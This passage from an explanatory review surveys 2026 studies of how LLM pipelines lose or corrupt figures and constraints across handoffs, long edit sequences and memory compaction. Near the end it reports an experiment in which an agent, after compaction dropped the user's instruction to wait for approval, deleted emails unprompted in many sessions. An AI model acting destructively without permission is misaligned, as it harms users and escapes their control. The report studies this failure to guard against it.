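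The formats preserved the false name that Zeng planted about as often as the true name, which lasted to the sixth call in 86% to 100% of matching chains. The planted error didn't noticeably damage the other eleven facts, although in free prose the data are consistent with a loss of up to 13 percentage points.

A wrong number could do more damage, or be easier to notice, because other figures often depend on it, but Zeng didn't plant one.

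### Editing a document and undoing the edit

Besides passing on short messages, many pipelines reorganise budgets, split files or convert tables. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests this kind of work with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of 310 sets of real documents and editing tasks across 52 fields, from Python code and accounting to recipes and music notation.

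Every task comes with a second instruction that reverses it. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger from the non-profit Hack Club into one file per expense category, and a separate call merges the files back into chronological order. If both calls are perfect, the result is the original ledger, so the researchers can measure errors without writing a correct answer for every task. A full test has ten such round trips, or 20 interactions. The main document, such as the ledger, is typically 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and the model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that it doesn't need.

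For each field, a program splits the original and final documents into parts and scores how similar they are. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each make up 40% of the score, and the tips make up 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it sharply.

The table shows the scores of six of the 19 models.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
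| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The best three models lost about 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50%. The scores cover everything in a document, so a 25% loss doesn't mean that a quarter of the numbers were wrong. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready in 11 of the 52 fields, and Python was the only field in which most models were ready.

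Scores after a few interactions were a poor guide to scores after many. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost equal after two interactions but 16 points apart after 20. The product rule was also a poor guide. Applied to GPT-5.4's first round trip, it predicts a final score of 56%, but the actual score was 71.5%. Repeated tasks may partly explain the difference, because most documents had fewer than ten tasks, so the test used some tasks twice. In a smaller experiment, GPT-5.4 ended at 87.1% when it repeated a single task ten times and at 66.9% when the tasks varied.

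### Sudden failures and wrong entries

Most of the damage to documents happened in a few bad round trips, although the averages look like a slight decline with every edit. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a loss of at least 10 points in one round trip. Such failures caused 81% to 86% of the three best models' losses, and occurred in 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs, 50% of Claude Opus 4.6's and 55% of GPT-5.4's.

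This is more like the table that loses its "in thousands" heading than like single wrong digits scattered over many reports. It also makes the problem easy to miss in testing. A developer who checks three of Gemini's runs has about a 24% chance of seeing no critical failure.

Weaker models mostly deleted content. Missing entries accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for the two Claude models, whose errors were mostly in entries that were present but wrong. A gate that counts ledger entries can detect missing ones, but not changed amounts. These percentages have the same limitation because they also rely on entry counts. If a model drops one payment and invents another, the count doesn't change, and the error is recorded as a wrong entry.

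A round trip can also hide an error. Suppose a model splitting a ledger by category puts a $500 travel expense in the office supplies file. When the next call merges the files by date, the expense returns to its old place and the ledger gets a perfect score. But any category totals calculated from the split files would have been wrong for both travel and office supplies.

Asking another model to compare the documents can't replace checking their parts. When the two versions were similar in length, GPT-5.4's ratings of how well a document had been preserved had a correlation of only 0.47 with the benchmark's scores. Model judges often gave high ratings to documents with serious errors because the documents looked much like the originals.

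Tools did not help either. Four GPT models scored 6 points lower on average when they could read and write files and run Python code. Even GPT-5.4, which scored 3 points lower, often wrote out files itself instead of changing them with code. The benchmark deliberately leaves out tasks that a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet, so this result is not evidence against using code to copy or convert figures.

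### Numbers in the edited documents

None of the DELEGATE-52 scores measure accuracy on numbers alone. Laban and colleagues report that models do badly with earnings statements and do worse with recipes than with code. Both kinds of document contain many figures but also a lot of prose, and errors in either could lower the score.

Documents with more numbers actually survived slightly better. This comes from an analysis of single round trips by GPT-5.2, and the effect was small (0.16 on a scale where 0.2 conventionally counts as small). Such documents also tend to be more repetitive and more rigidly structured, which went with better scores too. A comparison between groups of fields suggests that the share of numbers explains little:

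| Group of fields | Words containing a digit | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science and engineering | 17% | 97.3% |
| Code and configuration | 8% | 95.6% |
| Creative work and media | 13% | 94.4% |
| Structured records | 13% | 91.5% |
| Everyday documents | 10% | 89.9% |

Code had the fewest numbers and the second-best score. The kind of edit may matter more. Tasks that required splitting and merging or sorting entries into categories had significantly lower scores, while tasks that required numerical reasoning did not. When splitting, merging or sorting, a model has to move each figure along with everything that belongs to it, and can attach it to the wrong entry. But all of these correlations were below 0.1, and they come from one model.

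Document length had a much clearer effect. Laban and colleagues cut five documents, including an accounting ledger and a spreadsheet, to different lengths and gave them to GPT-5.4 without any irrelevant files. After 20 interactions, the average score was 91.4% for the 1,000-token versions and 59.9% for the 10,000-token versions.

One of the accounting tasks is to convert the amounts to euros, which shows why an edit can be hard to reverse even when the model makes no mistakes. At an invented rate of €0.92 per dollar, $0.06 becomes €0.0552, which rounds to €0.06. Converting that back gives $0.065, or $0.07 after rounding. The model can restore the original only if it keeps more decimals or a record of the dollar amounts. Many of the benchmark's tasks include a separate file for information that an edit would otherwise destroy, such as the original order of sections. A pipeline could keep its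 original figures in the same way.

### Microsoft's clarification

After the paper attracted a lot of attention, Microsoft, where its authors work, published a clarification. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test that doesn't measure a model's overall capability or whether users get useful results. It gives the loss for strong models as roughly 19% to 34% over 20 interactions, which matches the range for the paper's best five models, and the loss for Python as less than 1% on average.

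Microsoft also points out that the test with tools used a simple setup, and that commercial systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks, specialised tools and human oversight. That is plausible, since the benchmark had no gates and nobody corrected a document between edits. The clarification supports reading the 25% more narrowly, as the loss in long sequences of unchecked edits. But it contains no measurements of a system with these safeguards, so it doesn't show how much of that loss a gate would prevent. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the claim, because it sells AI products for office work.

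The scores are also getting old. The version of GPT-5.4 in the test dates from March 2026, and the strongest models of December 2026 are newer than any of the 19 tested. Scores on this benchmark rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4 in 16 months, so newer models may well do better, but developers would need to rerun the test to find out whether they still damage documents.

### Why the short briefs survived

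After six calls, Zeng's strong model still had at least 97.3% of the facts. After six interactions in DELEGATE-52, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 85.4%. Differences in model ability are unlikely to explain this gap, because DELEGATE-52 included some of the strongest models available in the spring of 2026.

The tasks were very different, however. In the relay of briefs, a model copied a message of about 150 tokens whose format changed only at the first call. In DELEGATE-52, a model restructured a document perhaps 20 times as long, in a new way each time, with several irrelevant files alongside. The scores also differ in coverage, because twelve questions about a brief can't detect an error outside those twelve facts, while the document scores cover thousands of tokens.

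Results from DELEGATE-52 suggest that length explains much of the gap. When GPT-5.4 edited 1,000-token documents without irrelevant files, it still scored 96.1% after six interactions, close to the lowest score in the relay of briefs. This average comes from just five documents, so the comparison is rough. Removing the irrelevant files from the main test also helped, raising GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%.

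This suggests that a pipeline that edits long documents could keep the limits separate from the text it edits. For example, a treatment plan might go through many rounds of restructuring while its maximum doses, with their units and conditions, are kept in a short block that every stage has to copy verbatim. Neither study tested this arrangement, and if the first stage extracted a limit wrongly, the later stages would copy the error.

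## Experiments in which each stage transforms the figures

The models in Zeng's relay and in DELEGATE-52 were supposed to leave the content unchanged, but most pipelines transform it. One stage might extract figures, another calculate growth rates from them, and a third explain the results in prose. Two experiments from 2026 tested pipelines of this kind. One planted wrong figures in a financial report and traced them through to the final output. The other added no errors and measured how much accuracy a pipeline loses because its later stages don't receive the original problem.

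### A wrong cost figure in a financial report

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a four-stage pipeline. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency. Each later stage receives only the previous stage's text, so the reviewer can't compare the report with the filings.

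Singh and Pawar used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of exact-answer questions about US company filings. Right after the researcher's stage, a program changed two or three figures per question, 346 in total. It moved amounts up or down by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

The paper's main example is Boeing's cost of goods sold. The correct figure is $63.1 billion, but the researcher's text gives $71.2 billion:

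| Stage | What happens to the figure |
| --- | --- |
| Researcher | reports costs of $71.2 billion |
| Analyst | calculates an increase of 8.3% over the previous year |
| Writer | explains the increase by supply chain disruptions |
| Reviewer | approves the analysis as well structured and sound |

An increase of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies costs of about $65.7 billion in the previous year. Costs therefore fell by about 4% according to the example's own numbers, and the writer explained an increase that never happened. Correcting the 71.2 in the finished report wouldn't be enough, because the report would still contain the 8.3% and the explanation about supply chain disruptions.

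The example may be only an illustration, because $71.2 billion is 12.8% above the correct figure and the program was supposed to change amounts by at least 15%.

### How often a judge noticed

After each stage, Singh and Pawar looked for the planted errors in two ways. GPT-4o read the text without seeing any sources and flagged suspicious claims. A simple program compared the numbers with the benchmark's answers and evidence, and with the researcher's text from before the errors were planted.

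| Text by | GPT-4o | Number matching | Found by at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the pipeline makes errors invisible by turning checkable facts into calculations and then into prose. That probably explains part of the decline, but some of it may simply be due to omission. A writer with 500 words has to leave figures out, and the judge can't flag a wrong figure that is no longer in the text. In a later experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, about a third of the planted values were missing from the writer's text even though nobody had checked anything. The detection rates don't separate such omissions from errors that the judge overlooked. They also don't show how many correct figures GPT-4o flagged, so a judge that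 flagged every figure would score 100%.

Singh and Pawar also gave the researcher's text to four other models. Llama-3-70B found 51.4% of the errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.5%, DeepSeek-V3.2 75.7% and Qwen3.5-397B 87.0%. Planted percentages were easier to spot than planted dollar amounts, and even Qwen missed 14% of the dollar amounts. Singh and Pawar call this a structural ceiling that better models can't overcome. Some limit must exist, because a judge without the filing can't detect that a plausible $71.2 billion should be $63.1 billion. But detection rates ranged from 51% to 87%, so the choice of model still matters a great deal.

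### Checks at every handoff

In the next experiment, Singh and Pawar used Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four roles and compared three versions of the pipeline: one with no checks, one with a check after the reviewer, and one with a gate at each of the three handoffs. The checks matched numbers to within 2%. When a gate found a wrong figure, it marked the figure and sent the next stage an instruction to use the corrected one.

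| Result | No check | Check at the end | Gate at each handoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Rating for consistency (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The drop to 16.2% is too large for chance to explain. Singh and Pawar's end check, by design, could not correct anything, because no later stage existed to act on it. The first two columns therefore describe two runs of effectively the same pipeline, and the 2.3-percentage-point difference between them is probably ordinary variation. Singh and Pawar still take the drop to 16.2% as proof that the timing of a check matters more than the method.

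The same applies to the ratings. Singh and Pawar attribute the fall from 4.44 to 3.93 to the gates. But the rating with the gates was only 0.23 lower than the rating for the pipeline without checks, which is less than the 0.28 difference between the two pipelines that did the same thing. The model that rated the reports also had no access to the correct figures, so its ratings couldn't reflect whether a report was right.

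A fairer comparison would let the end check send a faulty report back to the writer. Such a check might do quite well, since number matching still found 67.1% of the errors in the reviewer's text in the first experiment. But there would be more to repair, because by then the report contains the 8.3% and its explanation as well as the 71.2. A gate before the analyst can stop all three. This is a good reason to check early, though the experiment didn't measure how much checking early helps.

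The gates also had reference values to compare against, whereas a gate in a working pipeline usually has only the source document. It would have to work out which of several hundred numbers in a filing a figure should match, and a misattributed figure matches one of them exactly. The planted errors were also easy to catch because most amounts were off by at least 15%, far outside the 2% tolerance, and none of the errors changed only a period or a condition. Singh and Pawar expect lower detection rates for errors below 5%, which they didn't test.

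Catching an error didn't always lead to a correct report. In 87 of the 266 cases that the gates caught (32.7%), the wrong figure disappeared but the next stage didn't pass on the correction, so the figure was missing. A missing cost figure makes a financial report less useful. If the figure were a spending cap, the action stage would have no cap to apply. Singh and Pawar suggest putting the correct value directly into the next stage's context, which seems sensible but is untested.

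### The four-state model

Singh and Pawar also offer a formula for predicting how many errors survive. They model an error as a Markov process, in which the chance of moving to the next state depends only on the current state. The four states are a raw fact, a derived figure, a narrative and an invisible error. Each gate has an escape rate, the share of planted errors that it doesn't flag. Multiplying the three rates gives the predicted survival:

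0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

The measured survival was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to rounding and format changes, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B", which can make the matching program miss a figure.

A bigger problem is that the formula overestimates how many additional errors the later gates catch. The first gate flagged 261 of the 346 errors and missed 85. The formula assumes that the second gate then catches 51.7% of those 85, or about 44, which would bring the total to 305. But all three gates together caught only 266, so the second and third gates found five errors that the first had missed.

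The 51.7% is a share of all 346 errors, and the first gate had already flagged nearly all of those. The gates run the same program, so if the first can't match a figure because of its format, the next probably can't either. A pipeline with three identical gates is therefore much less safe than the product of their escape rates suggests. A gate that works differently, for example by recalculating the 8.3% from the filing, might catch more of the errors that the first gate misses.

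The third escape rate, 89.3%, is misleading for another reason. The table below shows how many planted values remained in the text after each stage.

| Text by | Without gates | With gates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Analyst | 92.2% | 70.2% |
| Writer | 65.9% | 24.6% |
| Reviewer | 60.7% | 16.2% |

Only about 85 planted values were left in the writer's text when the third gate checked it, and the gate flagged 37 of them (44%). Most of the errors counted as escaping this gate were no longer in the text, so the rate doesn't support the paper's claim that errors in prose are almost impossible to recover.

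The table also gives reason to doubt the advice to invest in the first gate before all others. That gate flagged 75.4% of the errors, yet 70.2% of the planted values still appeared in the analyst's text. The steep drop came one stage later, after the second gate had flagged many of these values again. The analyst may have repeated each wrong value next to its correction, leaving the writer to drop it, or the models may have needed a second warning. A run with only the first gate would tell these explanations apart, but Singh and Pawar didn't include one.

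### Which handoff to check first

Because every planted error entered at the first stage, the first handoff was bound to look like the best place for a gate. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) planted faults at every position in more than 100 workflows for reasoning, mathematics and programming. Faults in the final stage did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Faults in the middle did the least, because later stages often corrected them. Stages that combined the output of several others were also more vulnerable.

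Sherlock therefore checks the final stage first and the initial stage second, which is nearly the opposite of Singh and Pawar's advice. Unlike their end check, Sherlock can respond to a failed check by returning to the last verified output and repeating the affected steps. The two recommendations address different risks, since a final check can catch a figure that the last stage got wrong, and an early gate can stop a wrong figure before others depend on it.

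Errors that nobody planted also seem to enter early. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems and trace each failure to its origin. In the median run, the error entered after 18% of the steps. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents notice an early error and recover. Many of the errors were bad decisions that involved no figures.

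### The same pipeline with and without the problem

A pipeline can also fail when no stage writes a wrong number. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) had open models solve mathematics problems in four stages. The first stage lists the quantities and the question, the second writes the expression to calculate, the third calculates it, and the fourth formats the answer.

In the strict version of this pipeline, each stage after the first sees only the previous message. In the re-grounded version, it also sees the original problem. Everything else stays the same, including the model, the prompts and the maximum length of each answer. Bu and colleagues call the difference in accuracy between the two versions the decomposition tax. They measured it on 21 models with 1 to 24 billion parameters, using 200 school word problems with awkward numbers from GSM-Hard and 200 harder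 problems from mathematics competitions from MATH-500.

These are the results on MATH-500 for the model with the largest loss and the three newest models:

| Model | Strict pipeline | Re-grounded pipeline | Single call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15.0% | 55.5% | 79.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

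Gemma-3-12B solved almost four times as many problems when each stage could see the question. Hiding the question caused a loss clearly above zero for 17 of the 20 models compared on MATH-500 and 16 of the 20 on GSM-Hard. But re-grounding didn't make the pipeline worth building for these tasks. Where a single call beat the strict pipeline by more than five points, re-grounding typically recovered 63% of the gap. Even when every stage could see the question, the four-stage pipeline beat a single call in only 17 of 104 comparisons.

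The re-grounded stages also read more text, which might help regardless of its content. To test this, the researchers gave each stage a placebo, a copy of the problem with at most one word left and blanks in place of the rest. The placebo had the same layout and at least 60% of the extra tokens, but the three models that received it scored 0.5 to 1 point lower than in the strict pipeline. A copy with half of the words recovered almost none of the loss, and one with three quarters recovered 15% to 40%. A stage apparently needs most of the problem before the copy helps. The researchers ran the placebo only on GSM-Hard, though, and the largest losses occurred on MATH-500.

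### Every number survives and the answer is wrong

The first stage's instruction made a large difference. It asked for "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked", and a model can follow that perfectly and still lose the problem. Suppose a source reads:

> The project may spend no more than $12,000 a month. This month it has spent $7,000 on computing, including $2,500 for storage. How much more may it spend?

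The storage costs are part of the $7,000, so the answer is $5,000. The first stage writes this list:

- Monthly limit: no more than $12,000
- Spent on computing this month: $7,000
- Spent on storage this month: $2,500
- Question: how much more may the project spend?

The list has lost only the word "including", so the next stage subtracts both amounts from the limit and gets $2,500. Every number in the list still has the right value, unit, period and label, and the limit has kept its direction. Support and survival are therefore both 100%, even when a quantity counts only if its record is intact.

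If the source had read "plus $2,500 for storage", the list would be identical and $2,500 would be correct. A later stage that receives only the list can't distinguish the two sources, so either reading will be wrong for one of them. If the stage wrongly treats storage as included, the project can exceed its cap by $2,500.

To test a simple remedy, Bu and colleagues told the first stage to also pass on "every relationship stated between" the quantities. In a three-stage pipeline with Gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, they combined this instruction with two ways of writing the message. The table shows how many percentage points the strict pipeline lost in each case.

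| What the first stage passes on | As prose | As a list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

The extra clause reduced the loss with a list from 36.5 points to 7. It also reduced the loss for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard. Prose may have helped because it is hard to write a sentence about the two expenses without saying how they relate, whereas a model can leave that out of a list.

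This is consistent with Zeng's result that fixed JSON fields protected facts well once a small model had filled them in. Zeng's questions were about individual facts, such as a budget or a port number, which a schema can store, but mathematics problems depend on how the facts relate to each other. A schema could preserve those relations too if it had a field for them, such as "included in", but neither experiment tested such a schema.

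### Where to show the source again

In these experiments, an early stage was often the wrong choice for a developer who can re-ground only one, even though everything later depends on it.

Bu and colleagues built a three-stage pipeline. The first stage restated the problem in prose, including the relationships between its quantities. The second reduced this to a list of quantities, which lost information, and the third solved the problem. Showing the original problem to the second stage lowered Gemma-3-12B's score on MATH-500 by 2.5 points. Showing it to the third stage instead raised the score by 23.5 points, compared with 25 when every stage saw it. All seven models tested did better on both collections of problems when the original was shown to the third stage rather than the second.

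The spending example shows why. The stage that writes the list has instructions to list only the quantities, so it still drops "including" even if it sees the source again. But if the stage that does the subtraction sees the source, it can read that storage is part of computing.

The researchers also predicted, from the stages' prompts alone, which stages would benefit from re-grounding. They expected that a stage allowed only to write down an expression would need the problem, and that a stage allowed to reason from the beginning would manage without it. They fixed this prediction before testing two new pipelines, and it was wrong. In one of them, Gemma-3-12B gained 46 points from re-grounding the stage that was free to reason and only 9 from re-grounding the other. To find the lossy handoff, a developer therefore has to re-ground one stage at a time and measure which change helps.

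### When the handoff itself is wrong

A second experiment by the same group combines planted errors with re-grounding. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) put a false intermediate step and a wrong answer into the first stage's message, then varied how many later stages could see the original problem. They used four open models and 120 problems from GSM-Hard.

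With Qwen3-14B, the strict pipeline solved 56.7% of the problems when run without the planted error and 20.8% when run with it. Letting the next stage see the problem raised the score with the error to 53.3%, and showing the problem to all three later stages raised it only to 60%. Showing it to just the next stage added about 60 tokens to a pipeline that used more than 900 per problem. A single call still did much better, at 83.3%.

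The experiment also tested an inspector, an extra stage that reviews messages and corrects them. Giving the inspector the problem raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 60.8 points. Without the problem, the inspector changed none of the results for either Qwen model, and when there was no error to find, it lowered Phi-4's score by 19.2 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 13.3. The reviewer in the financial pipeline was similarly limited, since it had to approve a report without the filings.

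The models recovered from the error no better when each stage received the full history of earlier messages. If the first message contains the error, the history contains it too, so the history was not a substitute for the source.

Re-grounding can fail because a model may use the wrong figure even when it can see the right one. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five models a question, the evidence for answering it, and another model's answer. The tasks included database queries and questions about documents. When shown the other model's answer, the models got wrong 11.1% of the questions they answered correctly without it. The rate was 32% in the worst combination of model and task. In 77 of the 82 such cases that the researchers examined, the model gave the same wrong answer as the other model.

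Neither telling the models to prioritize the evidence nor letting them answer before reading the message reduced this effect. Pointing out exactly where the message was wrong helped more than a general warning, which suggests that a gate should identify the figure it rejects. Removing a correct message lowered accuracy by 20 to 25 points, so always removing the message isn't a solution. A stage that receives both a dosing sheet with 0.15 mg/kg and a handoff with 0.2 mg/kg could therefore calculate with 0.2 unless something compares the two figures directly.

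### What the two designs show about cause

Singh and Pawar planted each error, so they can follow a single figure through four stages, but they can't show how often a researcher stage would write a wrong figure unprompted. Their comparison of gates with an end check supports the conclusion that gates with reference values and the ability to make corrections remove many errors. It doesn't show how much of that comes from checking early, because the comparison changes several things at once, including the number of checks, their position and whether a later stage can act on them.

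They also have no matching runs without planted errors, which would show how many mistakes the pipeline makes anyway. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) used such pairs for agents that call tools, running each task once normally and once with a single wrong argument in the first tool call. Of the 516 tasks that agents answered correctly in the normal run, 286 (55.4%) went wrong with the altered argument. In 47 other cases, only the altered run was correct, which gives an idea of how much results vary by themselves.

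*The Decomposition Tax* changes only what the stages can see, so it is much stronger evidence about cause. Hiding the problem from later stages makes these pipelines less accurate. But the experiment scored only the final answers, and nobody compared the figures in the messages with those in the problems. The effect of the extra clause supports a convincing inference that the lists lose relationships, but it doesn't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from missing relationships and how much from missing or altered numbers.

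The loss is unlikely to be the same size in other systems. All the models tested were small and open. Bu and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a model from Anthropic lost only 3.8 points when it answered each part of a question in a separate context. On the one task outside mathematics that they could measure properly, the loss was smaller in all four comparisons. Common software for building multi-agent systems also passes on more than the last message by default, so the strict pipeline is closer to a worst case than to normal practice.

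Both experiments used linear pipelines, and other arrangements can behave differently. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with several kinds of teams in 260 configurations. On financial analysis, teams in which a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results achieved a relative gain of 80.8% over a single agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Errors spread less in teams with a coordinator than in those whose agents worked independently, which is consistent with the case for gates.

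Whether to split a task also depends on how much text it involves. A single call did best on these mathematics problems, but they are only a few sentences long. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare giving a task to a single agent with splitting it. A handoff loses some accuracy once, while a growing context can reduce a single agent's accuracy a little at every step. Splitting the task is better when those small losses add up to more than the loss from the handoff. That could happen in a pipeline that has to read dozens of company filings.

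## What survives when an agent's memory is summarised

A single agent needs no handoffs until its history outgrows the context window. It then has to continue from a summary of that history. Experiments from 2026 suggest that these summaries usually preserve the goal and the progress so far, but often lose exact values and standing limits.

### How compaction works

Software normally starts compaction when the history reaches a set share of the window. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write this condition as

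ℓ(H) ≥ αL

where ℓ(H) is the length of the history in tokens, L the size of the window and α the chosen share. With a window of 128,000 tokens and α = 0.8, compaction starts at 102,400 tokens. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual share at 90% to 95%.

A model, usually the one doing the task, then receives the history and a request to summarise it. Anthropic's default request is for anything that would help to continue the task, such as its state, the next steps and what the agent has learned, but it doesn't mention limits. The request in Pi, which the agent software OpenClaw uses, sets fixed headings, including one for constraints and preferences. The software then replaces the history with the summary.

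The length of the summary hardly depends on the length of the history. In tests by Wang and colleagues, histories of 10,000 tokens produced summaries of about 300 to 670 tokens, and histories of 100,000 tokens produced summaries of about 350 to 860.

A standing limit is easily lost when an agent's memory is summarised. Suppose a user says once, at the start of a long session, that no order may exceed $500. The last hundred messages are about suppliers and delivery dates, and the agent can place the next order even if the summary omits the limit. Salle and colleagues suspect that models keep what they need to continue a task and drop limits because those are needed only to continue it correctly.

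### Two thousand facts in 3,000 characters

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested how many exact values survive summarisation. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented facts about how strongly drugs bind to their targets, such as 47.3 nM for compound DRG-0042 and target TGT-017. With up to 7,000 facts in its context, the model answered almost every question correctly. It then compressed 2,000 facts from 111,000 characters to about 3,000. From this summary, it answered 40% of 20 questions correctly. For the other 60%, it replied that it didn't have the information instead of inventing a value. Software could respond to such a reply by looking up the source.

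The 40% is hard to explain, however. If 800 of the 2,000 facts had survived in 3,000 characters, each would have had fewer than four characters, which isn't enough for "47.3", let alone the names. In a second test, the same model answered no questions correctly at much lower compression:

| Model | No compression | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
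| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 10% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Claude Opus | 95% | 80% | 45% | 15% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 5% |

Zahn and Chana conclude that the loss comes from storing facts as prose and not from any particular model. That is plausible at high compression, because the values no longer fit. But at a ratio of 2, Claude Opus kept 80% and GPT-5.4 kept nothing, so the model mattered. GPT-5.4 could probably have kept every fact at that ratio by writing a table, since one of the benchmark's sentences has 88 characters and a table row with the two names and the value needs about 23.

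### A retry limit of 7 becomes 3

Another experiment by Zahn and Chana is closer to the problem of limits. They mentioned 20 project constraints, once each, in an 88-turn conversation. All of them differed from what a developer would normally choose. For example, the program had to retry a failed operation up to 7 times instead of the usual 3, and the response time limit was 73 milliseconds instead of 100. The model then summarised the conversation, did more work, and summarised again.

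| Round of compaction | Total compression | Constraints intact | Partly intact | Lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 9 times | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| Second | 17 times | 62% | 1% | 37% |
| Third | 31 times | 46% | 1% | 53% |

These are averages over five runs. The product rule predicts 0.91³, or 75%, after the third round. But the summaries also became shorter relative to the original, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repeated summarising from that of tighter compression.

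The retry limit was among the constraints lost by the third round. This loss is harder to notice than a missing binding value, because a model asked for the binding value replies that it doesn't know. Nobody asks about the retry limit. The agent has to write some number into the program, and 3 is sensible, so a reviewer who doesn't know the limit was 7 has no reason to object. The program also works normally until an operation needs a fifth attempt. Zahn and Chana report that the model continued confidently with such defaults, though their results count lost constraints, not how often the model acted on a default.

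Their remedy is to store each fact outside the conversation as a Knowledge Object, which consists of a subject, a property, a value and the value's source. A database looks up the value by subject and property, so compaction can't change it. This method correctly answered all the questions about the 2,000 facts and the 20 constraints, but when users phrased a question unusually, it found the right entry only 80% of the time.

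That result depends on someone asking for the fact. An agent that no longer has the retry limit in its memory may not look it up, so the software would have to supply the limit whenever the agent writes code that retries something. The test facts also had exactly one value for each combination of subject and property, whereas the dosing sheet in the earlier example has two maximum doses, one for weights below 50 kg and one for 50 kg and above. The weight condition would have to be part of the property, or one limit could overwrite the other.

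### An agent that stopped waiting for permission

Wang and colleagues tested what an agent does after losing an instruction. They asked the open model gpt-oss-120b to go through an inbox of 460 emails and suggest which to delete, but added "don't act until I tell you to". The context was compacted once, at 100,000 tokens. After that, the simulated user wrote only "Keep going" or something similar and never approved a deletion.

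The agent deleted emails in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of 100 afterwards. The instruction was still in the summary in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of those, compared with 28 of the other 75. When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions, so having the instruction in context reduced deletions but didn't eliminate them.

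The 100 sessions came from only 20 runs, each continued with five different phrases, so the sample is effectively smaller than 100. No sessions continued to the same length without compaction, so some of the deletions might have happened anyway. Still, the large difference between sessions with and without the instruction in the summary suggests that losing the instruction caused many of the deletions.

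To measure such losses more broadly, the researchers built CONPACT, a set of tests with 15 constraints. They put one constraint at a time into the first user message of a long history, had a model summarise the history, and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the summary still contained the constraint. On average, 17% survived. The average hides large differences:

| Model writing the summary | Prompt | Agent using tools | Long research task | Chat |
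| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Anthropic | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Anthropic | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Anthropic | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Pi | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Anthropic | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Pi | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The 17% also includes two methods that write no summary and kept almost nothing. In the table, the open models averaged 9% and GPT-5.4-mini 50%, although GPT-5.4-mini had to summarise histories more than twice as long. The chat test was unusually hard because each history combined about 128 separate conversations. A summariser might reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as expired, even though the instruction began with "For the rest of this session".

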